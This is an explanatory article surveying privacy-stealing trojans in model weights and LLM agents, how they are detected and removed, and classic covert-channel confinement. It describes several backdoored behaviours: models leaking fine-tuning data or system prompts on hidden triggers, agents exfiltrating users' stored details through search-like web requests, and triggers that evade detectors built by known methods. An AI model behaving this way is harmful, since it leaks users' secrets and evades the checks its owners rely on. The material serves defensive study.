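Tampered code is still a threat to people who train models privately. Developers who download an open model often run code that comes with the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, a 2026 paper, describes tampered code of this kind that searches for secrets while the developer fine-tunes the model. These secrets include API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. Such random strings are hard to extract from a finished model by giving it the start of a sentence to complete, because they can't be predicted from ordinary text.

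An examiner can read such code like any other program, but that doesn't help when the adversary has tampered only with the weights.

### How a weight update can record an example

Feng and Tramèr put their trojan in the weights of a pretrained model, one that somebody else has already trained on general data. The victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private data with ordinary code.

The theft relies on the arithmetic of training. A linear unit, the simplest part of a network, multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more number, called the bias. When the network makes a mistake, training calculates an error for the unit, which measures how much its output contributed. Training then changes each weight by

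step size × error × the input number that the weight multiplies

and changes the bias by

step size × error

Dividing the change in a weight by the change in the bias therefore gives the corresponding input number. Suppose the input is *x* = (2, 5), the error is 0.3 and the step size is 0.1. The first weight changes by 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.06, the second by 0.1 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.15, and the bias by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Dividing gives 0.06/0.03 = 2 and 0.15/0.03 = 5, which are the two input numbers. An adversary who compares the unit before and after training can recover the input this way without knowing the error or the step size.

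An ordinary unit's inputs are harder to recover, because the unit learns from thousands of examples and the changes add up. Suppose a second example, (4, 1), follows with an error of 0.1. It changes the weights by another 0.04 and 0.01 and the bias by another 0.01. The total changes are now 0.10, 0.16 and 0.04, and dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (2.5, 4), which matches neither example.

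Feng and Tramèr therefore designed units that respond to very few inputs and stop responding after recording one. They compare such a unit to a latch, a circuit that stores one bit. Each unit that works as planned keeps a copy of one private example until training ends.

The adversary doesn't need to send a trigger, because the victim's own data activates the trojan. Even thorough testing before fine-tuning can't catch the downloaded model leaking, because the model doesn't yet contain any private data.

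### What the tampered models recorded

The researchers first tried this on a small image network with 64 tampered units. Most of the reconstructed pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. A few units recorded a blend of two pictures, and a few others failed to shut off and recorded nothing usable.

They then tampered with ViT, which classifies images, and BERT, which classifies text. Both are widely used transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. From ViT they recovered recognisable grey versions of training photographs, and from BERT nearly word-perfect questions, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?" Across the experiments they reconstructed dozens of examples from datasets of several thousand. That would be a serious breach if each example were a patient's file, but it would be of little use to a rival who wanted the whole dataset.

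The tampering also lowered the image model's accuracy on the photographs to 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary ViT. Making room for the trojan accounted for 3.7 points of the difference, and the trojan itself for the other 8.7. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an adversary could compensate by tampering with a larger model. They also report only the runs in which the fine-tuned model did not break down. A developer who also fine-tuned a clean model of the same type would have noticed the gap, but one without that comparison might have accepted 82.6%.

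The adversary in these experiments needs the fine-tuned weights, which many companies never release. The researchers recovered an image from a small network using only queries, fewer than 10,000 of them, but they did not do the same with the transformers.

An adversary can see more in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own machines and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. A dishonest server therefore sees the changes from a small amount of one participant's training before they are mixed with the effects of other training. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) reports that a trojan designed for federated fine-tuning recovered 59% to 79% of the training examples, in wording close in meaning to the originals. The four language models in the main tests had up to 3 billion weights, and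 the trojan did not affect their normal performance.

### When the training adds noise

Some organisations train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. The usual method caps each example's contribution to a weight change and adds random noise. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit, so that adding or removing one example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions.

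Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain person's record was in the training data. With ε = 1, the finished model can raise that to at most 73%. With ε = 8, the maximum is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit.

Organisations have still used values above 8. The limit describes a worst case in which the adversary watches every step of training, and many people assumed that someone who saw only the finished model would learn far less. Feng and Tramèr tested this assumption on an image network in which one unit responded only to a chosen record. They kept most of the network's layers fixed during training, which made the leak easier to calculate. The leak stayed within the theoretical limit but came close to it, even when the adversary could only query the finished model.

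### Asking whether a record was in the data

That experiment was only about whether one known record was in the training data. Finding this out is called membership inference, and it can be a serious leak. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

Models often give slightly more confident answers about examples from their training data, so membership inference sometimes works without a trojan. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a different paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, tampered with pretrained models to make membership inference work better. Their adversary chooses target records in advance, publishes the tampered model and later queries a version that a victim has fine-tuned. The table gives the share of training records that the adversary correctly identified when it wrongly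 flagged 1% of the records that were not in the training data.

| Fine-tuning data | Clean model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Invented personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Personal details from a public dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Medical notes with invented patients | 2.4% | 93.3% |

Suppose an adversary has a list of 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data. At the rates in the fourth row, the adversary would correctly flag about 5 of those 100 using the clean model and about 87 using the tampered one. With either model, the adversary would also wrongly flag about 99 of the others. About 5% of the flags would therefore be correct with the clean model, and about 47% with the tampered one.

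The image models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy after fine-tuning, and the language models got no worse at predicting text. But the conditions also favoured the adversary. The main language model had only 125 million weights, and the researchers put each personal record into the fine-tuning data ten times, which makes the records easier to memorise.

How the victim fine-tuned the model also made a large difference. Many developers use LoRA, which leaves the downloaded weights frozen and trains a small set of extra ones. With LoRA, the rate in the fourth row fell from 87.4% to 32.6%. With LoRA and weights stored at four bits each, it fell to 4.9%, compared with 1.6% for a clean model trained the same way. The adversary can't choose the victim's training method, so a trojan that works well at one company may barely work at another.

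### Recovering data by questioning the model

Membership inference requires the adversary to already have the record. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that the maker of an open language model can recover text that the maker has never seen.

In one scenario, a model's maker plants a trojan in it before release. A developer fine-tunes the model on private pairs of questions and answers, then offers the fine-tuned model to the public. The maker sends it a secret instruction, and it replies with questions from the developer's data. These questions can be more valuable than the answers, because they may contain what real customers asked, and anyone who has them can get answers from another good model.

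The researchers tested four models with between 3 billion and 32 billion weights, using two sets of 5,000 examples, one of general instructions and one mostly about finance. Under realistic conditions, they recovered at most 76.3% of the questions word for word. When they already knew which words the questions began with, they recovered 94.9% from the largest model.

Fine-tuned models also leak some questions without a trojan, so a model repeating a customer's question doesn't prove that somebody tampered with it. On the general instructions, a clean model with 7 billion weights revealed 9.1% of the questions when the researchers sent it the same instruction, compared with 39.6% for the tampered version.

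The attack works only if the developer trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which several common fine-tuning tools do by default. The adversary also has to send many requests. The researchers collected 2,000 replies for each opening word they tried, or 100,000 replies for 50 words and 600,000 for 300. A service that counted each customer's requests might notice.

Many of the replies were also wrong. Even with a correct opening word, only about 20% to 50% of a typical reply matched a real question. The adversary would have to work out which replies were genuine, though those that come up repeatedly are more likely to be.

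A developer would struggle to notice the trojan from the model's ordinary work, since the tampered models did as well as clean ones on general tests. Clean training weakens some backdoors, but more rounds of fine-tuning on the private data could make this trojan more effective, because the model learned the questions more thoroughly.

### Memory backdoors

Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, addressed how to tell genuine records from invented ones. Their tampered models store chosen training examples under numbered triggers, so the adversary can retrieve them one by one. With the image models, numbers that had no stored example produced only noise. The adversary must first tamper with the victim's training code or data, which takes more access than the maker of an open model needs at the start, but afterwards only has to send queries.

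Researchers fine-tuned a language model with 783 million weights on programming exercises and had it store 10,000 of them. When they retrieved each one, 96% of the programs did the same thing as the original, as judged by another AI model. The tampered model passed only 28% of its ordinary programming tasks, compared with 31% for a clean one, so it must have been reciting stored programs rather than solving the exercises.

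It did much worse with general text. Of 5,000 stored examples, about 27% came back nearly perfect and about 37% at least recognisably similar. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many letters or medical notes an adversary could recover.

A tampered image classifier can leak pictures through the scores it returns, one for each category. A classifier with 100 categories returns 100 scores, and the tampered model used them as the brightness of 100 pixels. The adversary could assemble one small colour picture from 27 replies, or 5,000 pictures from 135,000. A vision transformer returned 5,000 good-quality pictures, but its accuracy at its normal task fell from 71.4% to 62.2%. Older types of image network could store only one or two hundred pictures.

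The researchers also recovered a complete set of about 3,000 brain scans from a model that marks regions in medical images. Such a model returns a full image for each input, so each output can carry much more data than a list of scores. Its normal performance fell by about 4%, which a hospital could easily blame on difficult data.

### Secrets a model handles in use

A trojan can also leak information that the model receives while in use. Developers usually begin each conversation with a hidden text, called the system prompt, that tells the model how to behave and may contain confidential business rules. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trojan that makes a model reveal this text when the input has a certain length. The wording of the input doesn't matter, so a tester who tried thousands of suspicious phrases might still miss the trojan.

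The researchers then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles into categories. The trojan still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean copy. In this case the adversary is a user who knows the trigger and reads the reply.

A trojan may also make a model share personal information where it shouldn't. In January 2026 Goel, Emde and colleagues published *Privacy Collapse*, a study of whether AI assistants share personal information only where appropriate. One of their tests has 493 scenarios in which an assistant has seen something private and then has to write to somebody. For example, it might be writing to a client after reading about a colleague's illness in private notes. The researchers trained four models to respect privacy normally but use personal information freely when a request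 began with a trigger word. The models behaved well without the trigger word but leaked more personal information when it was present.

The training data contained no leaks, so someone searching it for privacy violations would have found nothing wrong. It showed two kinds of assistant doing the same office tasks. One kind asked permission before looking through the user's emails and files, and the other looked without asking.

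This trojan is an incomplete way to steal secrets because it has no channel for sending them to the adversary. It makes the model reveal secrets to whomever the assistant is writing to, so the adversary benefits only by being one of those people.

Goel and colleagues' main finding was that the same failure can happen without an adversary. When they trained models only on the assistant that went ahead without asking, with no trigger, the share of scenarios the models handled correctly fell by 70% on average. Training on ordinary data also lowered scores, by 20% to 24% for sympathetic conversations and about 19% to 20% for computer code that prints out its internal values, but by under 2% for school mathematics. Models trained on the sympathetic conversations or on customer-service chats did about as well as before on a standard safety test. Oversharing by an assistant is therefore weak evidence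 of a trojan.

### Agents that send data out themselves

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) studied a trojan that has its own channel for sending out data. Many agents keep notes about the user between conversations, such as a name, location and contact details, and many can also search the web. When a user's question contains the trigger words, the tampered agent looks up its notes and sends them to the adversary's server in a web request that resembles a search. The agent also answers the question, so the user sees nothing unusual.

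The researchers tested open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion weights in a closed environment with invented users. They counted an activation only when the model read its notes and then sent a request to the adversary's server. For each setting, they used 1,000 questions with the trigger and 5,000 general questions without it.

| Words in the trigger | Activation rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
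| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

The tampered models scored 0.9% lower than the originals on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation. A buyer would be unlikely to notice such a small difference.

The triggers were ordinary words from the intended victims' work, such as the names of two programs for broadcasting live video. The false activation rates were measured on general questions, so they don't show how often the trojan would activate among people who broadcast video. It would probably do so often, as the adversary intends. A buyer who tested the model on questions from their own trade might therefore trigger it on the first day, without guessing a secret phrase. The answers would look normal, so the buyer would notice only by reading the record of the agent's web requests.

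The trojan can make an agent leak in this way only if the agent has stored personal information and is free to contact any web address.

Zhang and Pei also considered longer conversations, in which the adversary's server sends back replies that lead the agent to get more information from the user. They modelled these conversations instead of measuring them, and they describe the results as upper bounds. If the user always cooperates, they estimate that the adversary would get about 7.8 of 10 personal details after five turns. If the chance that the conversation continues in the adversary's favour is 50% at each turn, the estimate falls to 2.6, and at 25% it falls to 0.8. The formula printed in the paper gives lower figures, between about 5 and 6.5 details for the fully cooperative user. The measured activation rates are much better evidence than these estimates.

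### Whether this has happened outside the laboratory

None of these papers documents a real theft by a trojan in a model's weights. The researchers worked with public or invented data, planted the trojans themselves and knew the triggers.

Sensitive data does reach the places where such a trojan could take it. The confirmed privacy failures involving AI models show this, although they had causes other than trojans. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* lists several of these failures. In 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator found that ScatterLab, a chatbot company, had trained on private chats that still contained names, phone numbers and addresses. In 2024 the same regulator found national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. In 2026 Canadian regulators found that sensitive information had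 remained in conversations used to fine-tune two of OpenAI's models, despite filtering and human review.

Thieves may not have needed to tamper with a model's weights so far. The software trojans of 2026 took passwords and keys directly from developers' computers, which is quicker than hiding them in a model and recovering them later.

The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against some of these attacks than others. An adversary who recovers questions by querying the model hundreds of thousands of times, or whose agent sends personal details to an outside server, leaves entries in someone's logs. An adversary who extracts training data from published weights only has to download a public file and can do the rest on a private computer.

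## Testing a trained model for a hidden trigger

An adversary can extract secrets from a published model unnoticed, so the owner has to examine the model itself. The examiner always has the weights and can usually run the model. Some examiners also have the model it was derived from, or a collection of similar models for comparison. Detection methods differ mainly in which of these they need. The best evidence on how well the methods work comes from TrojAI, IARPA's programme on AI trojans.

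### The TrojAI test sets

NIST ran the programme's tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the testers trained 19,264 models, about half with trojans, for tasks ranging from reading street signs to recognising malware. The largest had 9 billion weights. Competing teams practised on labelled models, then submitted their detectors as finished programs. NIST ran these on hidden models, using machines with no internet connection so that nobody could inspect the models by hand. A second hidden set showed whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions.

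The triggers became harder to detect over time. An early one was a coloured polygon on a street sign. Later ones worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some were colour filters over the whole picture. The testers also tried to make the models accurate, because detectors kept mistaking ordinary errors for trojans.

The main score was the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

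### Reading the weights

Weight analysis examines a suspect model without running it, but needs many clean and trojaned models of the same kind for comparison. The examiner computes simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest and average weights, and trains a classifier on them to tell clean models from trojaned ones.

A hidden trigger can leave signs in a model's weights. In many image classifiers, the last layer has one row of weights for each category. If the trigger makes the model put every picture in the same category, that category's row has to respond to a much wider range of inputs than the others, so its weights often add up to an unusually large number.

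One weight-based detector scored 0.99 on two sets of malware classifiers and took about ten minutes to scan each set. It scored 0.95 on models that answer questions about a text, but only 0.72 on classifiers of network traffic.

Differences in neuron order can also make the weights of two networks hard to compare. Networks that started from different random weights may do the same job with their neurons arranged differently, so the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th in the other. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised another detector's score from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers. But it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of networks that had started from the same weights, because sorting discards each weight's position.

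Weight-based detection gets worse as models grow. A large network has spare capacity, so a trojan can consist of many tiny changes that look like normal variation. Khilar cites a study in which a weight-based detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

An examiner who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to isolate what fine-tuning changed. Khilar used this difference to recover part of the trigger. The method also needs about six clean fine-tunes of the original model, but no trojaned examples, and it doesn't require running the suspect model.

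For each word or word fragment, the method measures the effect of fine-tuning in the early layers. It then ranks the words and fragments by how far this effect exceeds the usual level in the clean fine-tunes. In the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the fragment "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. It ranked a piece of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two families of small models. But it failed completely against two kinds of attacker who knew how it worked, one of whom evaded it without losing any activation rate or accuracy. Finding no suspicious word therefore does little to rule out a backdoor planted by a careful adversary.

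The tests covered one artificial task and no model with more than half a billion weights. The method raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both of which were trained with a different setting than the comparison models. An adjusted version flagged none of the six, but this is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

### Searching backwards for the trigger

Trigger inversion means running the model to search for an input that makes it misbehave. The search needs a few clean inputs and a lot of computing time.

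1. Choose a category that the trojan might produce, and add a small patch to some clean pictures from other categories.
2. Calculate how each pixel of the patch should change to push the model's answer towards the chosen category. This is the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, applied to the input instead.
3. Repeat until the model puts most of the pictures in that category, while keeping the patch as small as possible.
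4. Do the same for the other categories and compare the patches. The trojan's category usually needs an unusually small one, because the model has already learned a shortcut to it.

The number of combinations can make this very slow. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to test each object detector, a model that finds and labels several things in one picture, when the time limit was ten minutes. Purdue University's team cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

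Clean models have weak spots too. A patch can fool a clean object detector more than half the time, while the triggers reconstructed by the search often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. The success rate alone therefore can't distinguish a planted trojan from a natural weak spot. A trigger that rarely works is probably even harder to find, because the search selects for inputs that work reliably. The coding agents that still uploaded credentials 7% of the time after clean training would be difficult cases.

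Searching for a trigger in text requires a different method than in images, because an examiner can change a pixel's color gradually but can't gradually turn one word into another. Purdue's team let the search use a blend of every word in the vocabulary, then looked for the words that had the most weight in the blend. This method scored around 0.9 on 3,839 text models. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked on images often failed on language until a team had done substantial work to adapt them.

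### Reading internal activations

A third group of methods examines a model's internal calculations as it runs. SRI International's team tested agents that cross a grid while avoiding lava, and measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the agent's choices. In their example, these calculations steered a clean agent away from the lava but not a trojaned one. Their detector scored 0.99, and 0.98 in a changed environment without any adjustment.

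A trigger can draw most of a language model's attention, the mechanism that decides how much each word affects the processing of the others. Khilar reports that a method based on this effect found 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms, after trying 510 ways of generating text from the models. That is a strong result, though on a small number of models.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used a similar idea to inspect prompts. Diffusion language models fill in many blanks at once instead of writing from left to right. The method blanks out each word of a prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes and how poorly the surrounding words predict the missing word. A trigger tends to score high on both because it controls the answer but doesn't fit the rest of the prompt.

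The researchers tested 40 trojaned models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts, the method caught 99.3% of prompts containing the trigger, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods. At that threshold, a service that receives a million clean prompts a day would wrongly block 50,000 of them. The method took less than a second per prompt. It can only detect a trigger that someone has typed, so it can filter prompts to a model in use but can't show before purchase that a model has no trigger.

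### Which methods won

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for weight analysis and for the methods that run the model, in seven of the rounds.

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Methods that run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Grid-crossing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
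| Android malware classifiers, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

In the two rounds with object detectors, the results of weight analysis depended heavily on its comparison models. The first round used two network designs and one set of pictures, so the comparison models closely resembled the hidden ones. The second used more varied designs and pictures, and the score fell from 0.96 to 0.75. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

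Many detectors were fitted too closely to the models of one round. When the testers ran the detectors from three image rounds on the models from all three, one team's entry did well on its own round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Purdue's later entries did better across rounds, though some of its first attempts in the last of these rounds had done very well on the practice models and badly on the hidden ones. A buyer should therefore expect any detector to do worse on an unfamiliar kind of model than its published score suggests.

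### Large language models

Two teams got perfect scores in the April 2024 round, but that round had only 12 hidden models and its triggers were fairly easy to find. Given "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase, because those words had appeared together so often in its fine-tuning data.

Purdue's winning method looked for the payload instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to continue it once given the first word, even without the trigger. The method tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues it the same way across many ordinary prompts. On 125 language models it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted methods that searched for the trigger and the payload together.

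This works best when the payload never changes. A leaked password is different for each victim, so only the fixed parts of the message, such as the collector's address, would repeat. The published tests don't show whether that would be enough.

For the next round, the testers built models that answered the question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently for each question. Reese and colleagues list no trigger-inversion score for that round. They conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. This seems right for abstract or contextual triggers, which give the search no short phrase to find, but it is too strong for fixed phrases with fixed payloads, which Purdue's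 method found reliably. Finding the exact trigger is harder than finding the payload. Khilar cites a competition in which searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as simply sampling random sentences.

### What an alarm is worth

Half of the TrojAI models had trojans, but the share among models that people download is probably much lower. If so, a larger share of a detector's alarms on downloaded models would be false, even if its error rates stayed the same.

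Suppose that a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 has a trojan. Among 100,000 models, 100 are trojaned and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are right is

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

| Share of models with a trojan | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
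| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

An alarm is still useful, since it raises the probability of a trojan from 0.1% to 1.8%. A second test with the same error rates would raise it to about 24% if the two tests' errors were independent. They may not be, because a clean model with a natural trojan could cause a false alarm in both. If the detector raises no alarm, the probability of a trojan falls to about 1 in 9,500.

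If one model in 1,000 has a trojan, a detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half its alarms to be right. To show that a detector was that good, a tester would need to run it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The largest TrojAI round for language models had 147 models, including the trojaned ones.

The examiner can also improve the odds of finding a trigger by choosing which models to test. A model from an unknown account that imitates a well-known name is a better candidate than one downloaded directly from its developer.

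### Removing a trojan

An owner who gets an alarm may prefer to repair the model rather than throw it away. There are three common approaches.

Retraining continues the model's training on clean data, with the mixed results described earlier. A harsher version first trains the model on randomly labelled examples until it can no longer do its normal task and the trojan is gone, then retrains it on that task with a small clean set.

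Pruning removes the neurons that seem to implement the trojan. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, the triggers still worked 24% of the time after pruning. The pruned models' accuracy on ordinary pictures was 71% if they had been trojaned but only 51% if they had never had a trojan, so pruning a clean model by mistake can greatly reduce its accuracy.

In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher's answers. Wang and colleagues used the trojaned model as its own teacher. The teacher was given prompts without the trigger, and the student was trained to match its answers with or without the trigger. After training on 512 ordinary prompts, the trojan's average activation rate fell from 95% to 1%, though the trigger still worked 4% to 5% of the time in the two models whose trojan switched off safety behaviour. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed. The method requires knowing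 the trigger, which in these tests came from the prompt filter.

TrojAI's score for a repair method was the share of the trojan's activation it removed times the share of normal performance it kept. The best method for image classifiers scored at least 0.94. It used a second network to correct the model's activations as the model ran, without changing its weights. SRI's team needed 288 similar classifiers to build that network, half of them with known trojans.

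The results for language models were much worse. On one published leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52 and left the triggers working 66% of the time. Judging from the leaderboard's averages, 12 of the 21 hidden models had trojans. A clean model counts as fully repaired if its performance is unchanged, so a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43.

### Why nobody can certify a repaired model

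An owner who knows one trigger can test whether it still works, but that test won't reveal other triggers, and some of the TrojAI models had four. Even for a known trigger, 100 failed attempts can't rule out an activation rate of a few percent, which may be enough to steal secrets.

Examining the weights can't always show whether a model has a working trojan either. In one of Khilar's models, the method ranked part of the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working, so a trace of a trigger doesn't prove that a trojan still works. Removing the trace doesn't prove that the trojan is gone, since Khilar's backdoor survived after the examined weights were restored. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some simple networks no efficient test could determine whether there is a trojan.

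Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a Trojan an unsolved problem. If the owner can get a model from a better-documented source, replacing the suspect model is safer than repairing it.

### Leaks that do not appear in the answer

Most of these tests rely on the text of a language model's answers. The TrojAI language models added advertisements, wrote fixed sentences or gave condescending answers, all of which a reader could see. Wang and colleagues had another AI model read the answers to decide whether their repairs had worked.

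A test that checks only the model's answers would miss a leak through a tool call, such as the web requests of Zhang and Pei's trojaned agent, even when the trigger was present. The same test might also make a failed repair look successful. Testing the model without tools would miss the leak too, because the model couldn't make the request.

Trigger inversion has a related weakness. The tester must specify what kind of misbehaviour to search for, and "send a web request to an unfamiliar address" is much harder to specify than "call this stop sign a speed limit".

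An examiner should give an agent the same tools it will have in use and test it in a closed environment. The agent's files and notes should contain invented passwords and personal details, and the examiner should record every tool call in full, including addresses and search terms. An invented secret in an outgoing request is strong evidence of a leak, even if the agent's answer looks normal. The test has to include the trigger to expose the leak, so the examiner should use varied tasks from the agent's intended job.

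## Limiting what an undetected trojan can send

An owner may run every practical test on a component, find nothing, and still not know whether it is clean. The remaining option is to assume that it contains a trojan and limit what it could send. The owner can do this without knowing the trigger or having a clean reference or the source code, because it depends only on what can leave the component.

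### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who wants to use someone else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. A program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong answers, but a leak usually leaves none. Confining a program means running it so that it can't leak, even if that stops it from working, so a trojan that tries to escape may crash.

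Lampson listed several ways for a program to leak data. It could store the data until its owner next uses the program, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send a message. If the owner sees the customer's bill, the program could encode a few bits in the amount. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program could measure the effect.

Total isolation would prevent all of these leaks, but a program that can't call any other program can't ask the operating system for a file. Lampson's more practical rule is that when a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust the second program or confine it too.

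The operating system is usually the program the customer has to trust. Karger and Schell's 1974 report gives three conditions for the part of a system that checks access to data. It must be tamper-proof, it must check every access, and it must be small enough to be proved correct. Large operating systems fail the last condition. The altered ScreenOS devices, which their owners had bought to protect their networks, failed the first.

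### The rule against writing down

Ordinary file permissions don't confine a trojan, because it has the same access as the user running it. The 1993 guide to covert channels in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government computer-security manuals, concludes that confining a trojan requires rules that individual users can't change.

The best-known rules of this kind come from a model that David Bell and Leonard La Padula developed at the Mitre Corporation. Every file has a classification, such as Secret, and every program runs at a level. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the rules in modern notation. An untrusted program running at level *L* may

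- read a file only if the file's classification is *L* or lower, and
- write to a file only if the file's classification is *L* or higher.

The program can therefore write only to places classified at least as high as everything it can read. Suppose a text editor with a trojan runs at Secret and tries to copy each document to a file for an outsider without clearance. The outsider can read only unclassified files, which the editor can't write to. The editor can make a Secret copy, but the outsider can't open it. The system doesn't have to recognise the trojan, because it stops every untrusted program running at Secret from writing to unclassified files, whatever the trigger.

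The rule also blocks legitimate work, since someone working at Secret can't send an unclassified note even if it contains no secrets. The model therefore exempts certain trusted programs. A login program would need an exemption because it reads the stored password hashes and then tells an unidentified person whether a guess was right. A trojan in an exempt program escapes the rule, so there should be few of these programs, and examiners should check them first. Narrow exemptions also limit what a trojan can leak. If the login program can only answer yes or no, its answers can leak at most one bit per attempt.

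### Signals that break no rule

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that an experimental system satisfied the Bell–La Padula model, then hearing its designer explain how to leak data through it. A program at a higher security level could use up the shared disk quota, and one at a lower level could detect that no space was left, without either program opening a forbidden file.

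On the website Multicians, Tom Van Vleck, a designer of Multics, describes a faster channel. In about 1976 his colleague Bob Mullen showed him two programs on a busy Multics machine. Whatever someone typed into the first appeared in the second a few seconds later, with an occasional wrong letter. The first program signalled by reading or skipping certain pages of a public file. The second then timed its own reads of those pages, which were faster if the pages were already in memory. Van Vleck concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel.

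Some systems automatically raise a file's security label when the program creating it has read something more secret. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that this can open a new channel. For example, if outsiders can see whether a label has changed, they learn one bit from each label.

Millen reports that Bob Morris, a former NSA scientist, was once asked whether anyone malicious had really tried to use covert channels, and answered "Yes." Millen gives no details, so the answer doesn't show how often this happens or how well it works.

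### How long a leak takes

Covert channels tend to be slow, so the damage depends on the size of the secret. At one bit a second, a 128-bit key leaks in about two minutes, while a megabyte takes about 93 days.

| Channel speed | 128-bit key | Megabyte | Gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 bits a second | 18 hours | 127 years | 127,000 years |
| 0.1 bits a second | 21 minutes | 2.5 years | 2,500 years |
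| 1 bit a second | 2 minutes | 93 days | 250 years |
| 100 bits a second | 1 second | 22 hours | 2.5 years |

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 security standard, classed 100 bits a second as "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below one bit a second acceptable in most settings. That limit makes sense for documents, but keys are short enough to leak through slower channels. The guideline calculated that one channel in a secure version of Unix, which signalled only through whether a directory was empty, could carry 0.512 bits a second. That is below the limit, but it could leak a 128-bit key in about four minutes. Closing the channel would have meant changing how Unix deletes directories, which other programs relied on.

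The guide therefore recommends setting the limit according to the secret being protected. Its first example is a collection of 10,000 satellite images and a channel that leaks 10,000 bits a second. An image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so an hour yields less than 0.2% of the collection, and the guide calls this threat negligible. That is true only if the adversary wants most of the collection, because a picture of one particular site would leak in about 200 seconds.

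The other example is a system that creates 64-bit keys, each lasting eight hours. At 0.1 bits a second, a key leaks in under 11 minutes. At the guide's suggested limit of 0.002 bits a second, leaking a key would take almost nine hours, so the key would expire first.

An expired key can still be useful to an adversary who has recorded the traffic it encrypted, and a trojan can keep sending an old key after the owner has replaced it. Replacing keys often helps mainly by giving the trojan more to send. If the owner creates a new 128-bit key every five minutes, a channel of 0.1 bits a second can carry 30 bits in that time, so it can leak only about a quarter of the keys, or somewhat more if the adversary guesses the last few bits of each. If the owner used one key all year, the trojan could send it in 21 minutes and expose the whole year's traffic. The new keys have to be independent, because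 if the system computes them all from a master key, the trojan only has to send that one.

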